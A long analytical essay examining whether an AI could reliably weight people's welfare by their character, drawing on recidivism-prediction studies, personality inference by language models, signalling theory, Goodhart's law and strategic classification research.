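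Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They showed 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions each of real defendants, giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of previous offences, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Always guessing "no" would have been right 52% of the time, since 48% of the defendants were arrested again. A simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 questions.

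Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, but they suspected that its design had helped the human participants. Participants learned after every guess whether it was right, and close to half of the defendants reoffended, so there was no rare outcome to overestimate. When the researchers asked about violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11% of defendants, participants who got feedback were right 83% of the time and those who didn't were right 60% of the time. The participants kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. People who judge character are closer to the participants without feedback. Someone who wrongly decides that a colleague is heartless will probably never find out, and a character score trained on such judgements would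 reproduce the mistake.

COMPAS was right 89% of the time about violent crime, but predicting no violence from anybody would be right just as often. Risk scores can still be useful. In one dataset, the half of people rated riskier by a similar tool, LSI-R, included 74% of those who later went back to prison, while a random half would have included about 50%. A parole office with too few staff could use those ratings to decide whom to supervise. It would still be wrong to treat everybody in the riskier half as a future criminal, since only 9% of the whole group returned to prison.

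### Unequal mistakes

A score can also make different mistakes about different groups. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in Broward County, Florida. Of the people the tool marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years. The tool was about equally accurate for black and white defendants overall, but it more often wrongly marked black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to.

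| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Share flagged among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were thus about twice as likely as white ones to have been wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. The gap remained when people made the predictions instead of COMPAS. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that in Dressel and Farid's experiment, both the participants and COMPAS wrongly flagged close to 40% of black defendants who did not reoffend and fewer than 30% of white ones.

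Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of arrest whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had their facts right. As *Bias in the Machine?* explains, Chouldechova proved that if two groups' base rates differ, a score generally can't have equal error rates and also mean the same chance of arrest in both groups.

For example, suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20, which is 40% of the 50 who will not reoffend. In the second, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 12, which is 17% of the 70 who will not reoffend. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend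 is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

A character score trained on recorded wrongdoing would have the same problem. Groups can have different rates of recorded wrongdoing because their behaviour differs or because the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another. In either case, good people in the group with the higher rate would more often have their welfare given too little weight. An AI that used these weights in every decision would then favour other groups in hospitals, schools and everywhere else it was used.

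### Do more data help?

COMPAS uses little information compared with what a future AI might know about somebody. The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions based on far more. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams of researchers tried to predict what had become of American children and their families by the time the child was 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, collected through interviews, home visits and tests between the child's birth and the age of nine. They trained their models on the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers judged the predictions against hidden outcomes from the rest.

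The measure of success was R², which is 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship. They reached only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: eviction, a parent or other carer losing a job, the carer taking part in job training, and the child's grit. Grit, or perseverance, is the outcome most like a character trait, and knowing thousands of facts about a child reduced the squared error in predicting it by about 5%.

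Sophisticated methods hardly helped, since a standard statistical model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entry and better than many others. The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, so agreement between several AI systems about somebody's character would be poor evidence that they were right. All the teams tended to fail on the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades. Weighting welfare by character would depend most on judging morally unusual people correctly, and an AI system might have similar trouble with them.

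Salganik and his colleagues warn that the results cover six outcomes in one study and that other things may be easier to predict. Some of the outcomes were probably harder to predict than character, because whether a parent loses a job depends on the employer as well as the parent. The outcomes were also self-reported, so some of the error may come from inaccurate answers. The families gave their information years before the outcomes, whereas an AI might have a record from last week.

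### Reading personality from text

An AI might also have a person's emails, messages and conversations. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can estimate the writer's personality from these without special training. Most tests compare the estimate with the person's own answers to a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

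Language models' estimates of personality agree modestly with people's self-reports. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which estimates by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, based on people's Facebook posts, correlated with self-reports at .29 to .33. A study by Piastra and Catellani found correlations of about .25 to .40 for other written text. The highest correlations, between .3 and .5, are in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which describes an experiment in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four short texts.

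For a weighted sum, the relevant test is whether the AI would put two people in the right order. If the traits and the estimates both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .3 between them means the AI would order about 60 pairs in 100 correctly, and a correlation of .5 means about 67, compared with 50 by chance.

Studies that sort people into categories report accuracies between 50% and 70%. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* criticises some of the earlier studies for not reporting how many people were in each category. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether 70% accuracy is better than giving the same answer for everyone. If 70% of a group were agreeable, always answering "agreeable" would be right 70% of the time.

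*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a more favourable result, from a study in which GPT-4's predictions of people's questionnaire answers agreed strongly with their actual answers. Another study's high R², above 0.89, measures how accurately the models identified which traits tend to go together across people, so a model could score perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a particular writer is kind.

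Models newer than GPT-4 may well do better, and better test material may also improve results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) points out that earlier evaluations mostly used artificial text or labels from online workers, and offers a benchmark made from real interviews. But if self-reports are the standard, even a perfect model could only reproduce people's opinions of themselves.

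The Big Five also leave out most of what a character score is meant to measure. In the die-roll studies, agreeableness was the only one of the five traits with a clear link to lying, and it added no predictive value once Heck and colleagues took Honesty-Humility into account. Even a perfect measure of someone's Big Five traits would therefore be a poor guide to whether they would lie for money. Tests that compare a language model's estimate of someone's honesty with how honestly they behave seem to be rare.

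### One act, opposite intentions

All these predictions can be checked against something, even if it is only a questionnaire, but nobody can observe a person's intentions directly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that observing someone's behaviour, for however long, is not enough to infer their intentions.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R says how much the person wants each outcome. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and it includes every bias and mistake that comes in between. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

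p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose the observer knows π completely, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer still has one equation and two unknowns, so for any R there is some planner that turns it into exactly the behaviour observed.

Imagine a son who looks after his mother's savings and loses most of them. He may want her to be comfortable and be hopeless with money, or he may want to ruin her and be good at it. To get from one explanation to the other, reverse his wants, which gives −R, and also reverse his planner. The reversed planner −p does with any set of wants what p would have done with the opposite wants. The two reversals cancel, so

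(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists normally choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Reversing the wants and the planner adds very little to the program, so the theory that the son is loving and the theory that he is malicious are about equally simple.

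The simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the son wants nothing and just happens to act as he does. In another, he wants to perform each of his actions for its own sake, so he never makes a mistake. A believable account has to describe his actual wants and biases, which makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not strictly prove it.

Their example is a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which only an unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice bets on her hand. She may want to win Bob's money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The bet is rational for either aim, even though the aims are opposites.

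The tie breaks only if the observer adds assumptions about what people want or how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and write that they "cannot be deduced exclusively from observations". Several are available, and they give different answers about the son:

- People are mostly good at getting what they want. This makes the son look like a thief. AI researchers often use a version of it in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but it fails for people who make the same mistake again and again.
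- Hardly anyone wants to hurt their own mother. This makes the son look like a fool, and it would also excuse the few sons who really are malicious.
- What goes on in someone's head shows what they are after. If an observer could tell that Alice was calculating the odds and paying no attention to Bob's face, her aim would be clear. For a human being, this requires knowing what the activity in her brain stands for.

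People judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Most would feel able to judge Alice's motives after watching her play when she knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must already share many assumptions, which an AI could learn from human judgements. The theorem therefore doesn't make it impossible to infer intentions, but the answer depends partly on whose assumptions the AI uses. These differ between cultures. One study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

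If an AI weights people's welfare by their character, its designer's assumptions about intent determine how much weight it gives to everyone who has done harm while apparently meaning well. Statistics on how many such people turn out to be malicious would not settle which assumptions to make, because the records come from judges, juries and employers, who had to make the same kind of assumptions before they could call anyone malicious.

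## Do good acts still reveal good character when they are rewarded?

Most of the people in the studies so far had little to gain by seeming good. An AI that weighted people's welfare by their character would give them more to gain by it.

### When an act is evidence of character

An act is evidence of good character only if good people are more likely to do it than bad people. Claims about one's own character don't meet this condition. *Issues in Communication Game* explains that a message that takes no effort or sacrifice to send carries no information about the sender if every kind of sender wants the same response. Everybody would want a high character score, so an AI could learn nothing from people saying they are kind.

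The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a demanding act can be more informative. In his model, employers can see job applicants' education but not their ability. If less able people find studying harder, there can be an amount of education that only able people think is worth the effort. Employers can then trust that amount as a sign of ability, even if nothing the applicants studied is useful at work.

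Good acts can work in the same way if they are harder for bad people. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) point out in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that enjoying helping is equivalent to finding it less burdensome. Suppose that volunteering one Saturday a month lowers a kind person's welfare by 2 units and a callous person's by 6. What an observer can learn from someone's volunteering then depends on the reward.

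| Reward | Kind person | Callous person | What volunteering reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays at home | Stays at home | Nobody volunteers |
| 4 | Volunteers | Stays at home | The volunteer is kind |
| 10 | Volunteers | Volunteers | Nothing |

A designer could respond to the last row by asking for more Saturdays. Two Saturdays are a burden of 4 for the kind person and 12 for the callous person, so a reward of 10 would again attract only the kind one. But a weight that affects every decision an AI makes about someone, from housing to medical care, could be worth far more than 10. If it were worth 100, the designer would have to demand 17 Saturdays a month to deter the callous person, which is impossible because a month has at most five.

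How much someone must give up to do a good act also depends on things other than character. A kind nurse who works weekends may have to give up more to volunteer than a callous man with nothing else to do. If the man volunteers and the nurse does not, the AI will rate him as kinder.

### Raising the stakes

Character and the talent for displaying it both come in degrees. A simple way to combine them is

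x = c + s g

Here x is how well a person is seen to behave and c is character, as before. The new symbol g is how able or willing the person is to perform for a reward, and s is the stakes, or how much depends on the score. If s is 0, behaviour reveals character perfectly.

Suppose that c and g are unrelated and that people differ equally in both, with a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The variances of unrelated quantities add up, and multiplying g by s multiplies its variance by s². The variance of x is therefore 1 + s², of which character contributes 1, so

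share of the differences in behaviour due to character = 1 / (1 + s²)

| Stakes (s) | Share due to character | Pairs of people ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% |

The last column assumes that character and g both follow a bell curve. At s = 3, an AI would rank people barely more accurately than a coin toss would.

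Higher stakes can make a ranking wrong even when the people being ranked haven't changed. For example, Anna is kind but hates showing off (c = 1, g = −1), and Ben is rather selfish but good at performing (c = −0.5, g = 1). At stakes of 0.5, Anna scores 0.5 and Ben scores 0, but at stakes of 1, Anna scores 0 and Ben scores 0.5. Pooling observations would not help Anna, because Ben performs equally well every time.

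A reward would not change the ranking if everyone responded to it equally, because it would add the same amount to every score. But differences in g, how strongly each person responds, distort the ranking. Some people have more time and money for good deeds, know better which deeds the AI counts, or care more about their score.

How much behaviour reveals about character also depends on the correlation between character and g. If it is .5, so that better people also tend to perform better, character explains 57% of the differences in behaviour at s = 2, compared with 20% if the two are uncorrelated. If it is −.5, character explains none of the differences at s = 2, and at higher stakes good behaviour would be a sign of bad character.

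Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyse a similar model, in which people differ in their "natural action" and "gaming ability". They also find that when the stakes are higher, people's behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about how they would naturally behave. Showing that behaviour to additional observers can therefore leave the original observers worse informed. If landlords and employers began to consult an AI's character scores, people would have more reason to game them by raising their scores without becoming any better. The AI's own estimates could then get worse even if it had done nothing differently.

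### How rewards can spoil a good deed

So far, rewards have made people behave better but made their behaviour harder to interpret. Bénabou and Tirole show that rewards can also make people behave worse. They assume that people do good because they care about the cause, want the reward, and want to look generous and not greedy. Onlookers see the deed but not the mix of motives behind it. If generosity and greed are unrelated and vary equally across people, the stakes formula gives the weight onlookers should put on a deed as evidence of generosity, with the size of the reward in place of s.

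This weakens the third motive, because a deed that no longer looks generous does less for a person's reputation. To put numbers into Bénabou and Tirole's equation, suppose that the average amount of good people do is

4 + y + 15 / (1 + 0.04y²)

where y is the reward. The 4 is what people do because they care, y is what they add for the reward, and the last term is what they add to look generous. (The 0.04 means that people differ a fifth as much in greed as in generosity.) With no reward, the total is 19. A reward of 5 brings it down to 16.5, and the total does not get back to 19 until the reward passes 13.

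Bénabou and Tirole find support for this in an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity. The figures for men were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the rise from 28% to 37% was not statistically significant. Bénabou and Tirole explain the difference by assuming that women care more than men about being seen as compassionate. That fits the results, but the experiment did not measure it.

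The women who gave their payment away could show that they had not come for the money. Someone whose welfare an AI weights more heavily can give up that reward only if the designer lets people decline the extra weight.

Bénabou and Tirole cite plenty of evidence that rewards work, for example in paid jobs. But the finding that rewards sometimes discourage giving has been replicated at least once. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication by Holzmeister and colleagues of a 2017 study by Chao.

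Like money, praise makes good deeds a less reliable sign of character when some people care more about their image than others, because onlookers suspect that people are doing good for show. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, once publicity is high, making deeds eight times as visible only doubles the amount of good that people do for their reputation. It also cuts the share of variation in behaviour that reflects generosity to about a quarter of what it was.

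Researchers tested how payment and publicity combine in an experiment with 161 Princeton undergraduates. Each student raised money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. The first 200 pairs of presses earned the charity a cent each, and later ones earned less. Some students worked in private, while others had to tell the room afterwards how much they had raised and whether they had earned anything themselves. Some had the chance to earn as much for themselves as for the charity. When students were working for a charity that they thought their fellow students approved of, they made the following average numbers of pairs:

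| | No pay for the student | Pay for the student |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 548 | 740 |
| In public | 822 | 702 |

Without pay, having an audience raised effort by half. Pay raised effort by about a third in private but not in public, where unpaid students averaged 822 pairs and paid students 702, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 26 students who were paid well for speed averaged 1,290 pairs, so the students in public had not reached their physical limit. When unpaid students thought their fellow students disliked the charity, they worked no harder in public than in private, so they were not just showing off how fast they could type.

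The student experiment is good evidence that pay weakens the wish to look generous, but weaker evidence that pay can reduce good deeds overall. With only about 20 students in each condition, the exact numbers are uncertain. The researchers found a similar pattern among 151 people riding exercise bikes for charity in a gym at MIT, where pay added about half a mile in private and nothing in public. But they offered pay only in the last weeks of the campaign, rather than assigning it at random. Neither experiment measured what the audience concluded about anyone's character.

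### Faking goodness

Faking an answer on a questionnaire is easier than giving up a Saturday to help others. The extra 0.86 standard deviations that job applicants scored on fairness may not be spread equally among them. Suppose that half of them tell the truth and the other half exaggerate by 1.72 standard deviations, which gives the same average. If the two halves are equally fair in reality, all but two or three of the 100 highest scorers among 1,000 applicants will have exaggerated. An employer who hired the highest scorers would therefore hire more people who had exaggerated than one who chose applicants at random.

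Integrity tests, which employers use to screen out people who might steal, have the same weakness when they ask about stealing directly, since any applicant can see which answer will help. Psychologists disagree about how much this matters in hiring. One argument for using the tests anyway is that people who can work out what an employer wants to hear may also work out how they are expected to behave. A test could then help predict conduct at work without measuring honesty.

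The people who most advertise their goodness in everyday life may not be the best people. *Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities* (Ok, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who often display their own virtue and also often tell others about their suffering or disadvantages tended to score higher on the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (a manipulative and cynical outlook), narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers controlled for factors that make real mistreatment more likely, such as ethnicity and social status.

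Pretending to be a victim seems to be fairly common. Ok and colleagues asked 300 American and 1,509 Canadian adults whether they had ever pretended to be hurt or harmed to get something they wanted, and 34% of the Americans and 24% of the Canadians said yes. But many claims of harm are true. According to PsyPost's *New study suggests people with dark personalities weaponize victimhood to gain advantage* (2021), the researchers "strongly caution against" assuming that everyone who signals victimhood has dark personality traits.

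Bates, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Virtuous victimhood as a Dark Triad resource transfer strategy*, repeated part of this research in a preregistered study with two samples of 750 people in Britain. The link between narcissism and virtuous-victim signalling replicated well. The link with Machiavellianism also replicated but was small in the first sample, where someone one standard deviation higher on Machiavellianism scored only 0.08 standard deviations higher on signalling, with other traits held constant. Ok and colleagues had traced this second link to a specific part of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate people without regard for morality, but that finding did not replicate, and Bates and colleagues concluded that it was a false positive.

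The researchers describe virtuous-victim signalling as strategic manipulation, which goes further than their data. All the measures in these two samples were self-reports, and some of them overlap. A person who agrees with "I am the most caring person in my social surrounding" counts as narcissistic, and one who reports wearing clothes that show how caring they are counts as a virtue signaller. The same people are likely to give both answers. In the second sample, the researchers replaced the measure of victim signalling with one that includes a lack of empathy and a sense of moral superiority, which may partly explain why the links with dark traits were larger.

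The results on virtue signalling without any claim of victimhood are more useful for a character score. In the first sample, such signalling had almost no correlation with Machiavellianism (−.01) and a modest positive correlation (.34) with how much people said they valued being moral. This gives no sign that manipulative people are generally better performers, so the stakes formula's assumption that c and g are unrelated may not be too generous. But people had little to gain from signalling in an anonymous survey, and manipulative people might do much more of it if their score depended on it.

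Suspicion can also harm people who are telling the truth. PsyPost's *People who signal victimhood are seen as having more manipulative traits* covers later work by Karl Aquino, a researcher on the original study, on how observers judge people who claim to be victims. An AI that learned the same judgement would give less weight to some people's welfare because they had asked for help.

### Better behaviour without better information

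Rewards and reputation can still do a lot of good. According to Bénabou and Tirole, fewer than 1% of donations are typically anonymous, so charities would probably lose a good deal if nobody could take credit for giving. They also cite Patricia Funk's study of the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland, which made voting easier but meant that neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communities it fell.

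If people have some willingness to perform on average, raising s in the formula improves behaviour but makes character harder to infer. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the score is for. A designer who wants better conduct can accept it, just as a blood bank can accept donations without knowing why people give. But thanks or money could also improve conduct, without making anybody's illness count for less. A designer who wants the AI to favour people who really are good needs to know c, which becomes harder to infer as the rewards increase.

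Bénabou and Tirole warn that competition for a good reputation can also be wasteful. In what they call "holier-than-thou competition", people make sacrifices that improve their image but help no one. An extreme example would be someone who gave up every Saturday to do unneeded work.

Some signals stay informative even when they are rewarded. In experiments that Jillian Jordan and colleagues published in 2016, people could pay to punish a stranger for being selfish towards somebody else. Other participants then entrusted more money to the punishers, who did return more of it. So punishing was evidence of trustworthiness even though it could win a partner's trust. But the benefit was a few dollars at most, and as the Saturdays example shows, a signal that works at low stakes can fail at high ones.

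Rewards can also make it more informative when somebody does *not* do a good act. Suppose character is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and, as in a simplified version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, everybody responds equally to rewards. Without a reward, only the best fifth of people do a good deed. Their average character is 0.9, and everyone else's is 0.4. With a reward, all but the worst fifth do it. The average among those who do it falls to 0.6, so doing it is weaker evidence of good character, but the average among those who don't falls to 0.1.

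An AI might therefore learn more from refusals than from good deeds, as long as everyone could have done the deed. If a randomly chosen fifth of people can't do it because they are ill, busy or have never heard of it, they will make up more than half of those who do nothing, and the average character of that group will be 0.32 instead of 0.1. The AI would have to find out why each person did nothing to tell which of them were callous.

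## Can a character score be made hard to manipulate?

A designer who expects people to put on good behavior to raise their scores can try to account for this in the scoring rule. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to do this for exams, credit ratings and search rankings, and much of what they found applies to character scores.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more loosely, saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of "Goodhart effect", its term for any case in which optimising a measure breaks its link with the goal behind it.

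Regressional Goodhart occurs even when nobody manipulates the score. Choosing the people with the highest scores partly selects for errors in their favour. If half of the variation in scores is error, someone who scores 20 points above average is typically only about 10 points better than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but a designer can predict it and shrink each score towards the average using Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with what was already known. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this makes regressional Goodhart the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat.

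The correction depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. But if huge errors are more common than huge differences in actual character, the people with the highest scores can have worse character than those just below them. Suppose one person in a thousand has paid for the praise that fills their record. Most scores would be fairly accurate, but those people could make up almost all of the top of the ranking.

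In extremal Goodhart, a pattern that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. For example, people who give a tenth of their income to charity may well be kinder on average than people who give nothing. A man who gives away nine tenths while his children go without may be no kinder than those who give a tenth, but an AI that learned the pattern from ordinary donors would rank him first.

Causal Goodhart happens when the scorer changes the measure without affecting the goal. An AI might detect that kind people send more thank-you notes and start reminding everybody to send them. People would send more notes without becoming any kinder, and the notes would no longer help identify kind people.

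Adversarial Goodhart involves people with their own goals. It includes people doing good deeds for rewards, which makes those deeds harder to interpret. One form is named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a score that rewarded people for settling quarrels could lead them to start quarrels in order to settle them.

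### Raising the pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a contest between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and can change what Jury will see, but this takes money or effort, so he does it only when being accepted is worth more to him. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything. In the paper's example, children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

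Suppose that an AI gives extra weight to everyone who scores at least 60, and that the people who deserve it are those who would score at least 60 without gaming. A person loses 1 unit of welfare for each point gained by gaming, and the extra weight is worth 10 units. Someone on 53 will give up 7 units to reach 60 and end up 3 ahead. Someone on 45 would have to give up 15, so they won't game the score. Everyone above 50 therefore passes.

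The designer can fix this by raising the pass mark to 70. Adding up to 10 points now helps only people who start above 60, so the right people pass. The person on 53 would need 17 more points and gives up. But someone on 62, who used to pass without adding any points, now has to raise her score by 8 to get what she already deserved.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost to deserving people the social burden. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, a scorer who does better than the ordinary rule by allowing for gaming always increases the social burden. The table shows what happens to 100 people whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that 40 of them deserve to pass.

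| Pass mark | Undeserving people who pass | Deserving people who must pay | Average cost per deserving person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 1.25 |

People spend the same total on gaming in every row. Undeserving people spend it all when the mark is 60, and deserving people spend it all when the mark is 70. Milli and colleagues think that most institutions should choose something in between.

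A higher mark is harder still on people who must give up more welfare to gain each point. If a carer with no free evenings gives up 2 units of welfare per point, it is not worth her while to gain more than five points. If she starts on 63 and the mark is 70, she will fail, though she deserves to pass. Milli and colleagues show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the scorer becomes more accurate. The higher mark sorted people perfectly in the example only because everyone gave up the same amount of welfare per point.

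The designer also has to know what gaming the score costs people. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly perfect rule when the cost is simple, like the price of extra books. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be hard to find even a rule that small changes can't improve.

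However, a program that ignores gaming can end up little better than guessing. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced an experiment by Hardt and colleagues on detecting spam reviews. A program that ignored gaming was right 81% of the time at first, but only about 54% of the time once spammers could respond (guessing would have scored 50%). In tests on several other datasets, a program that accounted for such responses recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. But the responses were calculated from an assumption about how hard gaming is, not observed in real people, and nobody knows how hard it is to fake compassion.

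### Making goodness easier than faking

Some ways of raising a score are not gaming, such as studying for an exam. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) analyzes when a rule can get people to improve instead of cheat. Its main example is a class with a test and homework, but the same reasoning works for character.

Suppose an AI scores people's character using their neighbours' ratings of them and a log it keeps of their good deeds. Someone has an hour to spend on improving his score.

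| One hour spent on | Neighbours' ratings | Log of good deeds | Score if only ratings count | Score if each counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping neighbours | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Charming neighbours | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Faking the log | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |

If only the ratings count, the hour is best spent on charm. If both measures count equally, it is best spent on helping, even though helping is not the fastest way to raise either one. A faker would need 80 minutes, 40 on charm and 40 on forgery, to match the results of an hour of helping.

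If faking were faster and added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule could then make helping worthwhile, as long as better measurements never lower the score. They also prove that if any such rule can encourage the right effort, a weighted sum of the measurements can too. So the designer can use a simple formula but needs measurements that are hard to fake together. A rule that works now could stop working if software made forgery faster.

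Like other rewards, a rule of this kind can improve people's behaviour without showing who is good. It can also discourage things that people ought to do. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the writer Virginia Eubanks's concern that parents might avoid public services such as food stamps, for fear that a child-welfare risk tool that included the use of those services would label them high-risk. If getting treatment for addiction or anger lowered people's character scores, some would presumably go without it.

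### Making less depend on the score

The designer can also reduce the reward for gaming. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, calculate how far to go. Let b be how much a person's weight changes for each point of their score. A larger b means higher stakes, so behaviour is

x = c + b g

where c is character and g is the ability or willingness to perform, as before. Suppose that both average 0, have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. If the ideal adjustment to someone's weight is c and the AI uses b times x, the average squared error is

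(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first part comes from responding too little to character, and the second from rewarding performance.

| Rule | b | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Take the score at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep correcting the rule until it fits | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best possible rule of this kind | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking scores at face value is as bad as ignoring them. A designer who sees that, given how people now behave, each point of x indicates only half a point of character will reduce b to 0.5. People then perform less, so the scores become more informative and the designer raises b again. These corrections settle at b = 0.68. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the designer should set b below this value, because lower stakes give people less reason to perform and so improve the data.

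The designer will find it hard to keep b at 0.59. At that value, people's behaviour is honest enough that 0.74 would fit the data better, but if the designer raises b, people will start performing for the score more. An AI that always acted on its best current estimate of character would make this mistake automatically, so the designer would have to stop it from making full use of the information it has. Competition makes restraint harder still, because a bank that relies less on credit scores than its rivals do will make worse loans.

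Sudden jumps in the reward also encourage gaming. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg that recommends deciding partly at random. Suppose the chance of winning the earlier prize, worth 10, rose steadily from zero at a score of 50 to 100% at 70. Each extra point would add 5 percentage points to the chance. That is worth 0.5, less than the 1 that a person gives up to gain the point, so nobody would game the score. Of the 100 people in the earlier table, about 5 would get the wrong result, compared with 10 when the pass mark was 60. An AI doesn't need a lottery, because it can increase people's weights gradually with their scores.

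Both remedies discourage gaming by bringing people's weights closer together, so the more heavily a designer relies on them, the more a character-sensitive objective resembles the plain sum.

### Keeping the rule secret

A rule is harder to game if nobody has seen it. Hardt and colleagues note that people often defend keeping credit-scoring rules secret for this reason, and they accept that some classifiers may work only if they stay secret.

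Kleinberg and Raghavan generally don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Suppose the secret is a whole-number pass mark between 1 and 100, and people can apply with different scores but learn only whether they passed. They can find the mark in seven tries by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. A more complicated rule would take longer, but an AI that used character in every decision would give people many examples to learn from. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy gives an advantage to insiders who know the system. Those insiders could score higher than other people without having better character.

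Secrecy also makes it harder for a rule to encourage good behaviour, since people need some idea of what it rewards. They often know part of the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect what it measures. If a large neural network computed the score, everyone could lack that understanding, even if the designers published every detail.

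### Scores from how people treat each other

A designer could compute each person's score from how they treat everyone else, instead of choosing which acts to count. Scott Aaronson's blog post *Eigenmorality* (2014) starts from the idea that moral people cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. This definition looks circular because it uses the word "moral", but Google's founders used linear algebra to solve the same problem when they defined a web page as important if other important pages link to it.

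Everyone starts with the same number of credits. In each round, a person's new total is

a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + aₙmₙ

Here m₁ is the number of credits that the first member has now, and a₁ records how this person treats that member. Cooperating with somebody is worth more if they have more credits. After each round, the program rescales the credits so that they don't keep growing, and it repeats the process until they stop changing. The result is the principal eigenvector of the table of a's, hence the name "eigenmorality".

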